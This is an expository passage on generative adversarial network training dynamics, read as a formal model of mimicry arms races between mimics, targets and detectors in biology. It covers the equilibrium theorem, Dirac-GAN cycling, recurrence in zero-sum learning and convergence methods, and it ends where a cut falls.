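# Generator–discriminator dynamics in GAN training as a formal model of mimicry arms races

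## The GAN game and how it corresponds to mimicry

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One network produces imitations of some kind of data, such as photographs of faces. The other receives real photographs and imitations in equal numbers and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the second network to make fewer mistakes and the first to cause more. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design and compared the two networks to counterfeiters and the police, each forcing the other to improve until nobody can tell the fakes from genuine notes.

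Biologists have studied contests of this sort since the nineteenth century under the name of mimicry. A hoverfly is harmless, but it has the black and yellow bands of a wasp, and birds that avoid wasps tend to leave it alone. Over many generations, the birds may get better at telling the two apart, and the hoverflies may get better at resembling wasps. It is hard to settle in the field whether such a race ever ends, or who is ahead if it does, because nobody can write down exactly what the bird perceives or what the hoverfly gains. Researchers can write down the equivalents of both in a GAN, which makes it attractive as a mathematical model of mimicry, provided the two contests correspond.

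### Target, mimic and detector

Casey, Massey and Mishra (2020), in *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels*, describe the classic case, Batesian mimicry, as involving three parties: a mimic, the "model" it resembles, and a "dupe" that the resemblance misleads. Because machine-learning researchers use "model" for any trained network, "target" is a safer word for the thing copied. In a GAN, the target is the data distribution, meaning the probability of each possible photograph in the source of the training examples. The generator is the mimic. The discriminator corresponds to the dupe, and both can be called the "detector".

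*Mimicry in motion and morphology* defines mimetic signals as those that receivers have selected for their likeness to the target's signals. *Aggressive mimicry in a coral reef fish* infers that a mimic's signal evolves to fit the receiver's perception of both the mimic and its target, and that similarity as measured by a human observer can mislead. A resemblance therefore need only be good enough to fool the receiver. The same is true in a GAN. The generator never receives real photographs and learns about them only through the discriminator, so a difference that the discriminator does not respond to puts no pressure on the generator.

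Biologists have also drawn this analogy. In *Implications From the Analogous Relationship Between Evolutionary and Learning Processes*, Leong, Imaizumi and colleagues (2025) compare GAN training to the evolution of the leaf butterfly *Kallima inachus*, whose wings came to resemble dead leaves under pressure from predators. Although birds may evolve sharper discrimination in response, they caution that the mechanism is poorly understood and that avian vision appears to change rather little. If so, the corresponding GAN would be very one-sided, with a discriminator that hardly changes as the generator improves. The paper also notes that this sort of mimicry can either increase or reduce the number of forms within a species.

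### Networks, losses and games

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into output numbers. Its many adjustable settings are called parameters. To train a network, an engineer chooses a loss, a single number that is high when the output is bad and low when it is good. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, a computer calculates the gradient, which lists how quickly the loss would rise or fall as each parameter increases, and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Most machine learning applies this procedure to a single loss, and the process resembles a ball rolling down into a valley.

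A GAN has two losses, and each depends on the parameters of both networks, but each network updates only its own parameters. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, gives this as the reason to describe training as a game rather than an optimization problem. Whenever one player updates, the minimum of the other's loss can shift. The solution is a Nash equilibrium rather than a minimum, that is, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only its own. In the simplest version of the GAN, the game is also zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss and a single number describes both payoffs.

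That number is the value function. Write $p$ for the target's distribution and $q$ for the mimic's. The mimic $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$, and the detector $D$ gives each sample $x$ a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is genuine. The game of Goodfellow and colleagues is then

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))],$$

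where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first term is the detector's record on genuine samples and the second its record on imitations. Both are at most zero, and a detector that never erred and never doubted would reach zero on each. Because the logarithm plunges as its argument nears zero, a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. Training raises $V$ through the detector and lowers it through the mimic.

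### The best detector and the equilibrium theorem

Suppose the mimic stands still. What is the best the detector can do? Each possible sample $x$ contributes

$$p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1-D(x))$$

to the value, and an unrestricted detector can choose its score for each $x$ separately. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives $p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1-D(x))$, and therefore

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

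The expression curves downward in $D(x)$, so this is a maximum. For example, if a face appears three times as often among real photographs as among imitations, the right score for it is 0.75. A well-trained detector therefore in effect estimates the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ at every point, and Goodfellow regards this use of ordinary classification to estimate a ratio as what distinguishes GANs from other ways of learning to generate data.

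Now let the mimic move, against a detector that is always at its best. Putting $D^*$ back into the value function, and writing $m = (p+q)/2$ for the even mixture of target and mimic, gives

$$V(D^*,G) = -\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)$ is the average of $\log(p(x)/m(x))$ over samples from $p$, and it measures how badly $m$ approximates $p$. Half the sum of the two KL terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, $\mathrm{JS}(p,q)$, so the value is $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JS}(p,q)$. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, gives the standard proof that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree (except perhaps on outcomes of probability zero), so the same is true of JS. A mimic that lowers $V$ therefore reduces a measure of its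 difference from the target, and $V$ reaches its minimum, $-\log 4$ or about $-1.386$, only when $q = p$.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the equilibrium of the ideal game is perfect imitation, with a detector that scores everything ½. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. When $p$ and $q$ are equal, the best-detector formula gives ½ everywhere, so no other detector does better. Against a detector that gives everything the same score, all imitations do equally well, so the mimic cannot gain by changing.

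This also means that the mimic loses nothing by moving as long as the detector stays fixed. Only the detector's response penalizes a drift away from the target.

### A coin as the target

The smallest interesting case has two outcomes. The target is a fair coin, and the mimic is a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. Half the tosses come from each coin, and the detector sees one toss at a time.

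The best detector's score is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 0.357, for heads and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.833, for tails, so heads is weak evidence of the fake coin and tails is fairly strong evidence of the real one. The mixture $m$ lands heads with probability 0.7, which makes the two KL terms about 0.087 and 0.116 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence about 0.102 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The value of the game is about $-1.183$, a little above the minimum of $-1.386$.

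If the detector has to choose a label for each toss, it should label every head an imitation and every tail genuine. That is right for 90% of the fake tosses and 50% of the real ones, or 70% overall. No rule can do better, because a detector's accuracy on one toss is at most ½ plus half the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any event. Here that distance is 0.4, so the maximum is 70%. The table shows what happens as the mimic improves.

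| Mimic's chance of heads | Best score for heads | Best score for tails | JS divergence (nats) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.357 | 0.833 | 0.102 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 0.417 | 0.625 | 0.021 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 50% |

Halving the bias cuts the divergence to about a fifth but only halves the detector's advantage over guessing. The mimic's reward for further improvement therefore becomes small well before the detector's accuracy falls to chance.

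### What the theorem takes for granted

The proof assumes that both players have unlimited capacity, so the detector can represent any function and the mimic can produce any distribution. It also assumes unlimited data, because the averages in $V$ are taken over the whole target distribution rather than a finite sample. Finally, it assumes that the detector reaches its optimum at every step before the mimic moves again.

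Given all this, Goodfellow and colleagues also prove that training reaches the equilibrium. For any one detector, $V$ is linear in $q$, so the maximum over all detectors is convex in $q$, and small enough steps in $q$ lead down to its single minimum. Because the proof assumes that the detector is always optimal, it reduces the two-player game to minimizing one function.

Real training does not adjust $q$ directly. It adjusts the parameters of a network that produces $q$, and as a function of those parameters the objective is no longer bowl-shaped, as the 2014 paper acknowledges. No one trains the detector to completion between the mimic's moves either, because that would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, the detector would memorize its examples. The original procedure instead alternates $k$ detector steps with one mimic step, and the experiments used $k = 1$.

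The coin example shows why it matters if the detector lags behind the mimic. If the detector's scores stay fixed at 0.357 for heads and 0.833 for tails, the mimic does best by landing tails every time, which leaves it further from a fair coin than when it started. Barnett proves more generally that, against a fixed, continuous detector on a closed and bounded sample space, the optimal mimic maps every noise value to a sample with the highest possible score. A separate literature studies where networks settle when these assumptions fail.

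### The loss that engineers use, and what they use it for

A more immediate difficulty arises early in training, when the imitations are poor and the detector rejects them with near certainty. In the zero-sum game the mimic's loss is $\log(1-D(G(z)))$, which is almost flat in that region. If the detector computes its score by applying the logistic function to an unbounded number $s$, the logit, then the slope of the mimic's loss with respect to $s$ has size $D$. An imitation with a score of 0.01 produces a slope of only 0.01, so the mimic learns almost nothing from it.

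The 2014 paper also offers a remedy, which is to have the mimic minimize $-\log D(G(z))$ instead. The slope now has size $1-D$, which is 0.99 for the same hopeless imitation. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, this non-saturating loss leaves the resting point of training unchanged. Goodfellow says the motive is heuristic, to give each player a strong gradient when it is losing. But the two losses no longer sum to zero, so the theorem above describes a slightly different game from the one practitioners mostly use.

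The GAN game is still used in 2026, though less often to train a generator from scratch. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps, have become the standard image generators. GANs can still compete on their own. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) presents a simplified GAN that compares favorably with diffusion models on several image collections. But the more common use, as the survey in *One-Forcing* (2026) describes it for video, is as an extra stage of training that cuts a diffusion model's many steps to one or a few.

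*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) turns two Stable Diffusion models into one-step generators using only an adversarial loss and a penalty that steadies the detector. It uses the logistic detector loss and the non-saturating generator loss of 2014, and the one-step versions surpass the slower original models on the usual statistical measure of image quality. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) converts a pretrained audio model into a one-step generator in a similar way, and *AAD-1* (2026) does the same for video that the system generates piece by piece. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) adds the adversarial loss to the ordinary diffusion loss after the model has converged, but does not aim to reduce the number of steps.

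### Where the correspondence is loose

A GAN's training data stay fixed, but a species that is mimicked can evolve in response. Being copied harms a wasp, because every harmless hoverfly that a bird eats weakens the bird's association of black and yellow with danger. Targets that suffer from being copied should evolve away from their mimics, and there is field evidence that they do. The cuckoo finch lays its eggs in the nests of the tawny-flanked prinia, which throws out eggs that do not match its own, so the target and the detector are the same bird. Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023), in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, measured the complexity of the markings on 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs from Zambia, laid between 1970 and 2020. Prinia eggs were more complex throughout. Complexity rose by about 16% between the older and the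 newer eggs, with no detectable difference in pace between the species. A statistical classifier using complexity alone assigned 72% of the old eggs and 70% of the recent ones to the right species, so the mimic had made no measurable gain in fifty years. That accuracy is about the same as the best detector's in the biased-coin example. The study is correlational, though Dixit, Lund and colleagues give reasons to doubt that predators or climate explain the trend.

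A target can also escape mimicry by varying between individuals. *When perfection isn't enough* describes the African cuckoo, whose eggs very closely match those of the fork-tailed drongo at the population level. But individual drongos lay eggs with their own distinctive "signatures", so a cuckoo egg that would pass in one nest is a poor match in the next. In the theorem's terms, the detector can still win even if $q$ equals $p$ across the whole population, because each drongo compares the egg with its own clutch rather than the average drongo's.

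Another difference is that a GAN's generator receives the gradient of the detector's score, which specifies how to change every pixel of every imitation to make it more convincing. Goodfellow remarks that this makes the detector look more like a teacher than an adversary. Hoverflies get no such guidance from birds. Some are eaten and others are not, and the lineage must find its improvements by mutation. The simulations of Casey and colleagues are similar, copying strategies in proportion to their success and then altering some at random. So is Turing Learning, an earlier, independent invention that sets evolving mimics against evolving detectors. A GAN's fixed target and helpful detector both favor the mimic, which is a reason not to read the equilibrium theorem as a forecast about hoverflies.

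The zero-sum assumption is also doubtful in nature, though it is less obvious which side this favors. The "life–dinner principle" holds that prey should be ahead in an arms race because the prey risks its life and the predator only a meal. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, modeled this mathematically for predators and prey in general, not for mimics, and found that unequal stakes alone do not determine which side is under stronger selection. Prey usually outnumber their predators, so any one prey animal is seldom attacked, and that alone can make selection weaker on the prey than on the predator. In the special case where nothing else kills either animal, selection is equally strong on both, however sensitive the predator is to starvation.

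A mimic's success also depends on how rare it is. A GAN shows its detector real and fake samples in equal shares, while in nature a Batesian mimic does better the rarer it is. If the biased coin from earlier supplies only one toss in ten, heads comes from the genuine coin with probability 0.83 and tails with probability 0.98. A detector that maximizes its accuracy should therefore accept every toss, even though the imitation is as crude as before.

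Finally, neither loss in the basic GAN includes a penalty for elaborate imitation or close scrutiny. *Shibboleth* (Goodman, Caines and Foley, 2023) simulates outsiders who imitate a group's accent and insiders who listen for fakes. In that model, a more versatile mimic incurs a larger penalty when an insider catches it, and a more exacting listener incurs a larger penalty when a mimic goes undetected. Even so, the outcome depended more on how good the mimicry and listening were than on how heavy the penalties were. The nearest equivalent in GAN training is the gradient penalty, a term in the detector's loss that punishes steep changes in its output as the input varies. Engineers add it because the two networks often fail to settle without it, not to make the model biologically realistic.

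## Why the two players can circle forever

Training can fail to settle even with small networks and simple data. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) constructed a GAN with one parameter per player and proved that plain gradient training does not bring it to equilibrium. They named it the Dirac-GAN after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point.

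### A GAN with two parameters

The target always produces the number 0. The mimic always produces the number $\theta$, so the imitation is perfect when $\theta = 0$. The detector multiplies whatever it receives by a slope $\psi$, so $D(x) = \psi x$. Its score is an unbounded number rather than a probability, and a high score marks a suspected imitation, which reverses the convention of the 2014 game. The objective is

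$$L(\theta,\psi) = f(\psi\theta) + f(0),$$

where $f(\psi\theta)$ comes from the imitation and $f(0)$ from the genuine sample. As in the 2014 game, the detector's updates raise the objective and the mimic's lower it. The choice $f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$ gives the loss of Goodfellow and colleagues, and $f(t) = t$ gives a simpler version that is easy to solve by hand.

With only two points to separate, no detector would do better than a straight line. Under the 2014 loss, whenever the mimic is anywhere except 0, a steeper line beats a shallower one, so there is no best detector, only a limit. In that limit, $L$ equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence up to a scale factor and a constant. For two separate points this divergence is $\log 2$ whatever the distance between them, so a mimic at 0.001 does no better than one at 100. The proof that training descends to the minimum of the divergence relies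 on a slope that is absent here. The mimic can therefore learn only from a detector that has not reached the limit.

The only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$, where neither player can gain by moving alone. If the detector is flat, $L$ is the same for every position of the mimic, and if the mimic is on the target, $L$ is the same for every slope of the detector.

To see how training moves, suppose both players take infinitely small gradient steps. Then

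$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -f'(\theta\psi)\,\psi, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = f'(\theta\psi)\,\theta.$$

The squared distance from equilibrium is $\theta^2 + \psi^2$, and its rate of change is

$$2\theta\frac{d\theta}{dt} + 2\psi\frac{d\psi}{dt} = -2f'(\theta\psi)\,\theta\psi + 2f'(\theta\psi)\,\theta\psi = 0.$$

As one player moves closer to equilibrium, the other moves farther away, so the pair $(\theta,\psi)$ stays on a circle around the equilibrium. The circle's radius depends only on the starting point.

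The same conclusion shows up in the eigenvalues, which are the usual tool for larger systems. Close to equilibrium the motion is approximately linear, with the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -f'(0) \\ f'(0) & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The real part of an eigenvalue of this matrix gives the rate at which a small disturbance grows or (if negative) shrinks, and the imaginary part gives the speed at which it rotates. Here the eigenvalues are $\pm f'(0)i$, whose real part is zero, so a disturbance rotates without growing or shrinking. With the 2014 loss, $f'(0)$ is ½, so a small orbit takes $4\pi$, or about 12.6, units of training time.

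### Why the detector is steepest when the mimic arrives

With $f(t) = t$, the mimic moves at velocity $-\psi$ and the detector's slope changes at rate $\theta$. Starting from $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$, the solution is $\theta = \cos t$ and $\psi = \sin t$.

| Training time | Mimic's position $\theta$ | Detector's slope $\psi$ | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Mimic at rest, slope rising fastest |
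| $\pi/2$ | 0 | 1 | Mimic on the target, moving left at top speed |
| $\pi$ | −1 | 0 | Mimic at rest, slope falling fastest |
| $3\pi/2$ | 0 | −1 | Mimic on the target, moving right at top speed |

At the start the detector is flat and gives the mimic no direction to move in. But the mimic is to the right of the target, so a positive slope tells them apart, and the slope begins to rise. The mimic then moves left, toward lower scores. The slope rises more slowly as the mimic gets closer, but it keeps rising until the mimic reaches the target at 0. The slope is steepest at that point, so the mimic passes the target at top speed.

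The imitations are now to the left of the target, which gives the detector its first evidence that its slope is wrong. The slope starts to fall, but the mimic keeps moving away from the target while the slope is positive. By the time the detector is flat again, the mimic is at −1, as far from the target as when it started. The second half of the cycle mirrors the first.

Perfect imitation does not push the detector's slope back to zero. When $\theta = 0$, the two samples are identical and every slope gives the same $L$, so a detector that reaches this point with a slope of 1 keeps it. Mescheder and colleagues argue that the same thing can happen with photographs, which fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. Genuine samples constrain the detector's scores on the sheet, but not how steeply those scores change in directions that leave it. A steep change in those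 directions pushes even a perfect generator off the sheet.

The cycling may depend on the shape of the target. Mescheder and colleagues cite a proof by Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) that, under suitable assumptions, training converges if it starts near the equilibrium and both target and mimic spread their probability smoothly over the whole space. The Dirac-GAN violates those assumptions because its two distributions do not overlap until they coincide.

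Changing the loss does not remove the problem. The supplement to *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* shows that the non-saturating loss, which engineers mostly use, has the same eigenvalues $\pm f'(0)i$. With infinitely small steps its orbit does shrink, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. By the approximation in that proof, shrinking from a radius of 1 to 0.1 takes about 63 turns, and from 0.1 to 0.01 more than 6,000. Huang and colleagues put their modern loss, which scores each imitation relative to a genuine sample, into the same two-parameter setting. There it differs from the original loss only by a constant, so unregularized training again goes in circles.

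### Steps of finite size

Real training takes steps of finite size, and the order of the steps matters. Keep $f(t) = t$, start at $(1, 0)$ and use a step size $h$ of 0.1. If both players update at once, each responding to the other's previous position, then

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - 0.1\,\psi_k, \qquad \psi_{k+1} = \psi_k + 0.1\,\theta_k.$$

The first few positions are $(1, 0.1)$, $(0.99, 0.2)$ and $(0.97, 0.299)$. Each step follows the tangent to the circle, so it ends slightly outside the circle. By the Pythagorean theorem, each step multiplies the squared radius by $1 + h^2 = 1.01$, and the radius by $\sqrt{1.01}$. A full turn takes about 63 steps and increases the radius by 37%. After 100 steps the radius is 1.64.

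Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. With $h = 0.01$, one full turn takes about 628 steps and widens the orbit by about 3%. Mescheder and colleagues prove that simultaneous updates never reduce the distance from equilibrium in the Dirac-GAN, for any step size and starting point.

If the mimic instead moves first and the detector responds to its new position, the quantity $\theta^2 + \psi^2 - h\theta\psi$ stays exactly constant, which confines the pair to an ellipse. With $h = 0.1$, the radius varies between 0.976 and 1.026, even after a million steps. GANs are usually trained with alternating updates like these, which neither converge nor diverge here, although they do diverge when $h$ is above 2. Extra detector updates for each mimic update only make the rotation faster. Letting the two players learn at different rates didn't help either in Mescheder and colleagues' experiments.

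### Cycling in zero-sum games generally

Game theorists have found the same behavior as the Dirac-GAN's in a very large class of contests. Their standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both play heads half the time. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied what happens when both players learn by a sensible rule.

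Under the rule called "follow the regularized leader", each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned so far and favors the actions with the highest totals, while a penalty keeps it from committing entirely to one of them. Different penalties produce familiar algorithms, including forms of gradient descent and multiplicative weights. Multiplicative weights raises or lowers the probability of each action by a factor that depends on its payoff. One penalty produces the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which a type becomes more common when it does better than the population average.

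All these rules have "no regret", meaning that a player's regret shrinks to zero whatever the opponent does. Regret is the difference between the player's average payoff and what the best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight. Yet Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that when the equilibrium requires both players to mix all their actions, play is recurrent, meaning that from almost every starting point it returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often.

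The proof relies on the dynamics preserving volume in the space of accumulated payoff differences, so a cloud of starting points can change shape but cannot shrink to a point. It also relies on a conserved quantity, analogous to $\theta^2 + \psi^2$, that keeps play from drifting away. The result still holds when the players use different penalties, and it extends to networks of zero-sum contests. In games whose equilibria leave some actions unused, the players abandon those actions and then wander among the rest. Play converges only if the game has a unique equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. That exception is of little use to a mimic whose target varies, because the mimic has to vary too.

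These results are for continuous time. With finite steps, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) found in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that play moves away from a fully mixed equilibrium and toward the boundary, where players almost never use some of their actions. This is the same outward spiral as in the simultaneous Dirac-GAN, except that the players' strategies are probabilities and so stay bounded. The movement outward persists when the step sizes decrease over time and when the two players use different algorithms.

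A GAN is more complicated because training adjusts the networks' parameters, while the networks compete through the distributions and scores they produce. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Flokas and Piliouras, 2019) models this with players who control the inputs of smooth functions whose outputs enter a simple zero-sum game. Recurrence and cycles occur in this model too.

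### Why averages can converge when play does not

Textbooks often describe no-regret learning as converging to equilibrium in zero-sum games. This is true of the players' average strategies. Let $u(x,y)$ be one player's payoff and the other's loss, and let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the averages of their strategies over time. When the two players' regrets are added, the payoffs they actually received cancel, and what remains is

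$$\max_x u(x,\bar{y}) - \min_y u(\bar{x},y).$$

This is the total the players could gain by deviating from their average strategies. If both regrets approach zero, so does this gain, and the average strategies approach equilibrium. The calculation does not bound how far the players' current strategies are from equilibrium.

In the continuous Dirac-GAN, the mimic's average position converges to the target even though the mimic itself travels out to a distance of 1 on every cycle. Its position is $\cos t$, and the average of $\cos t$ up to time $T$ is $\sin(T)/T$, whose magnitude is at most $1/T$. Average regret can vanish even when play moves away from equilibrium. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves this for gradient descent with a fixed step size in two-by-two zero-sum games.

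Whether the average is useful depends on the setting. In matching pennies, a player can adopt the average frequency of heads. In the Dirac-GAN, someone could build a mimic at the average position. But a pool of all the imitations made during a cycle would be spread between −1 and 1, with most of them near the ends, and a detector that used $x^2$ would catch it easily. For a deep network, averaging the parameters isn't guaranteed to work, because the output is not a linear function of them. In nature, a bird encounters this year's hoverflies, not their average over the past thousand generations.

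Some algorithms do bring the players' current strategies to equilibrium, a property called last-iterate convergence. The best known are "optimistic" methods, in which each player extrapolates its next gradient from the last two. Earlier work had shown that optimistic gradient descent-ascent converges in this sense when the objective is convex for the minimizing player and concave for the maximizing one. In *Last-Iterate Convergence*, Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) extended the result to constrained problems using an optimistic form of multiplicative weights.

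*Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) notes that optimistic multiplicative weights, which it calls optimistic Hedge, reaches equilibrium in the last iterate only under certain conditions. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) explains that even then it can take arbitrarily long, although the average still converges at a rate of $1/T$ after $T$ rounds. According to *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025), lower bounds on the speed arise even when each player has only two actions. Taking turns helps the averages, and *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) gives them a $1/T$ rate as well, which fits the closed orbits above.

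The gap also appears when players have less information. *The Harder Path* (2026) considers "bandit" feedback, in which a player learns only the payoff of the action it took. This is closer to what a hoverfly lineage receives than a generator's full gradient is. The paper proves that when the players learn independently, the error of current play cannot shrink faster than $T^{-1/4}$, whereas the error of the average can shrink as $T^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes ten thousand rounds for the average and at least a hundred million for current play. Part of the reason is that when a player is close to its equilibrium strategy, the opponent's actions are almost equally good, so the opponent has little to learn from.

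### Between cycling and convergence

In *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems*, Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained a very simple GAN on real data. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs, each represented by 3,072 numbers. The generator adds a learned offset to random noise, and the detector is a single layer of weights followed by the logistic function. They started both players slightly away from equilibrium and used a step size of 0.2 and batches of ten samples.

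Simultaneous updates spiraled outward, and alternating updates fell into a stable cycle. A third method, extragradient, converged. It takes a trial step, measures the gradients there, then returns and uses those gradients for the real step. In the Dirac-GAN with $h = 0.1$, extragradient shrinks the radius from 1 to about 0.61 in 100 steps.

Grimmer and colleagues then added a penalty on the size of both players' parameters, with strength $\alpha$. As they increased $\alpha$, simultaneous training stopped diverging and settled into a cycle, which then shrank and collapsed to a point somewhere between $\alpha = 0.4$ and $0.6$. In this kind of transition, called a Hopf bifurcation, a resting point changes from repelling to attracting as the cycle around it disappears. The experiment reproduces the behavior of the Dirac-GAN on real data, but its generator can only shift a cloud of noise, so it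 cannot produce anything resembling a photograph. The experiment shows that the cycles persist despite noise and thousands of dimensions, but it does not show how deep networks behave.

In *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023), Becker, Pandit and colleagues allowed a much more flexible detector and calculated where the transitions occur. Their target and mimic are collections of points. The detector is a kernel function, roughly a sum of smooth bumps of a chosen width, and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ limits its overall size. They chose kernel functions because very wide neural networks behave approximately like them.

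In the simplest case of the theorem, one imitation is close to one genuine point of equal weight. Here the weights and the bump width are 1, and both players use the learning rate $\eta$. For $\lambda$ below 2, the eigenvalues that govern the mimic's motion are complex, and each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1 - \eta\lambda + \eta^2}$ on average over a full turn around the equilibrium. The table uses $\eta = 0.1$.

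| Penalty $\lambda$ | Long-run factor per step | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.005 | Spirals outward |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | On the border, neither growing nor shrinking |
| 1 | 0.954 | Spirals inward |
| 2 | 0.900 | Fastest approach |
| 3 | 0.962 | Approaches without circling |
| 25 | 1.500 | Diverges, overshooting at every step |

As the penalty approaches zero, the factor approaches $\sqrt{1.01}$, its value in the Dirac-GAN. A penalty below the learning rate slows the divergence but does not stop it. Too large a penalty slows training and eventually makes it diverge for a different reason. Becker and colleagues found in their calculations that most of the settings that converged fast had some rotation. A training run that oscillates can therefore still converge, provided the swings get smaller.

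In a single-layer GAN that can be solved exactly in high dimensions, learning rates and noise similarly determine whether training recovers the target, oscillates, fails, or collapses onto part of the target. A 2018 analysis identified these regimes. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) describes them and extends the model to correlated features, where the strongest combined direction of variation determines when learning begins.

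### Are coarse steps to blame?

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations*, argue that training fails because ordinary gradient steps follow the players' continuous motion too coarsely, not because the game itself is unstable. They agree that a purely rotational game would circle forever, but consider it a special case that does not apply to neural-network GANs. The detector's loss on genuine samples does not depend on the mimic, and it normally penalizes some detectors more than others, which gives the detector its own pull toward equilibrium. (In the Dirac-GAN this part of the loss is the constant $f(0)$, so the pull is missing.) With even a slight pull, the exact continuous motion spirals inward at a rate that does not depend on how fast it rotates.

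One toy example adds a pull of strength 0.1 to the detector's side of a rotating game. The exact motion shrinks to about an eighth of its size in 40 units of time, but it grows about sevenfold when the same time is covered in 200 simultaneous gradient steps of 0.2. Heun's method, which averages the gradients at the beginning and end of each trial step, converges with the same step size.

Qin and colleagues also trained full image generators this way, using a fourth-order Runge–Kutta solver, which combines four gradient measurements per step. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better imitations. On CIFAR-10, with a deep residual network, their method reached a best score of 11.85 and was at 12.50 after a million updates. A standard GAN of the time, which they retrained for comparison, reached 15.97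 but later worsened to 23.98. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, the best scores were 26.16 for their method and 37.05 for the standard GAN.

These are good results, but the solver was not the only change. Qin and colleagues also penalized large generator gradients, which could otherwise explode. Strengthening this penalty reduced the advantage of a second-order solver over plain gradient steps. The experiments therefore show that the combination works, but not how much of the gain comes from the solver's accuracy and how much from the penalty's effect on the detector's updates.

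There is also a theoretical reply, which is that rotation need not be pure to cause trouble. Suppose the eigenvalues are $-a \pm bi$, where $a$ is the pull toward equilibrium and $b$ the speed of rotation. The supplement to *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* shows that simultaneous updates converge only if

$$h < \frac{2a}{a^2+b^2}.$$

In the toy example this means a step size below 0.1, which is why 0.2 failed. If rotation is a hundred times stronger than the pull, reducing the distance tenfold takes about 46,000 steps even with the best step size. If rotation is a thousand times stronger, it takes 4.6 million. Mescheder and colleagues expect such ratios whenever the target's probability is spread smoothly but lies close to a thin sheet, as it may for photographs. They had earlier observed nearly imaginary eigenvalues for a ring of narrow clusters.

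González-Prieto, Mozo and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Dynamics of Fourier Modes in Torus Generative Adversarial Networks*. They approximated the objective of a periodic GAN by a sum of waves. With a single wave, closed orbits surround the equilibrium. Adding more waves can turn those orbits into slow spirals, inward or outward depending on the combination. The convergent paths are small perturbations of cycles, which would explain why a minor change in learning rate or batch size can alter the outcome of training. They checked the approach on a GAN with two parameters, so this is also evidence about small systems.

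Much of the objection is right. At a ratio of one hundred, the exact motion needs only about 37 turns for a tenfold reduction, so an accurate solver could do in a few hundred or a few thousand steps what takes plain gradient steps 46,000. But the solver cannot make the pull stronger, and when there is no pull it will keep following the circle. Grimmer and colleagues add that simultaneous, alternating and extragradient updates all have the same continuous limit, although in their experiment the first diverges, the second cycles and the third converges. The continuous motion alone is therefore not enough to predict what a training run will do.

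### Whether a better algorithm could always find a resting point

The usual algorithms can circle, and a series of results in 2026 showed that no efficient algorithm can find an approximate stationary point in every game. At such a point, neither player can improve by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ through a small change of its own, which is a weaker requirement than a Nash equilibrium.

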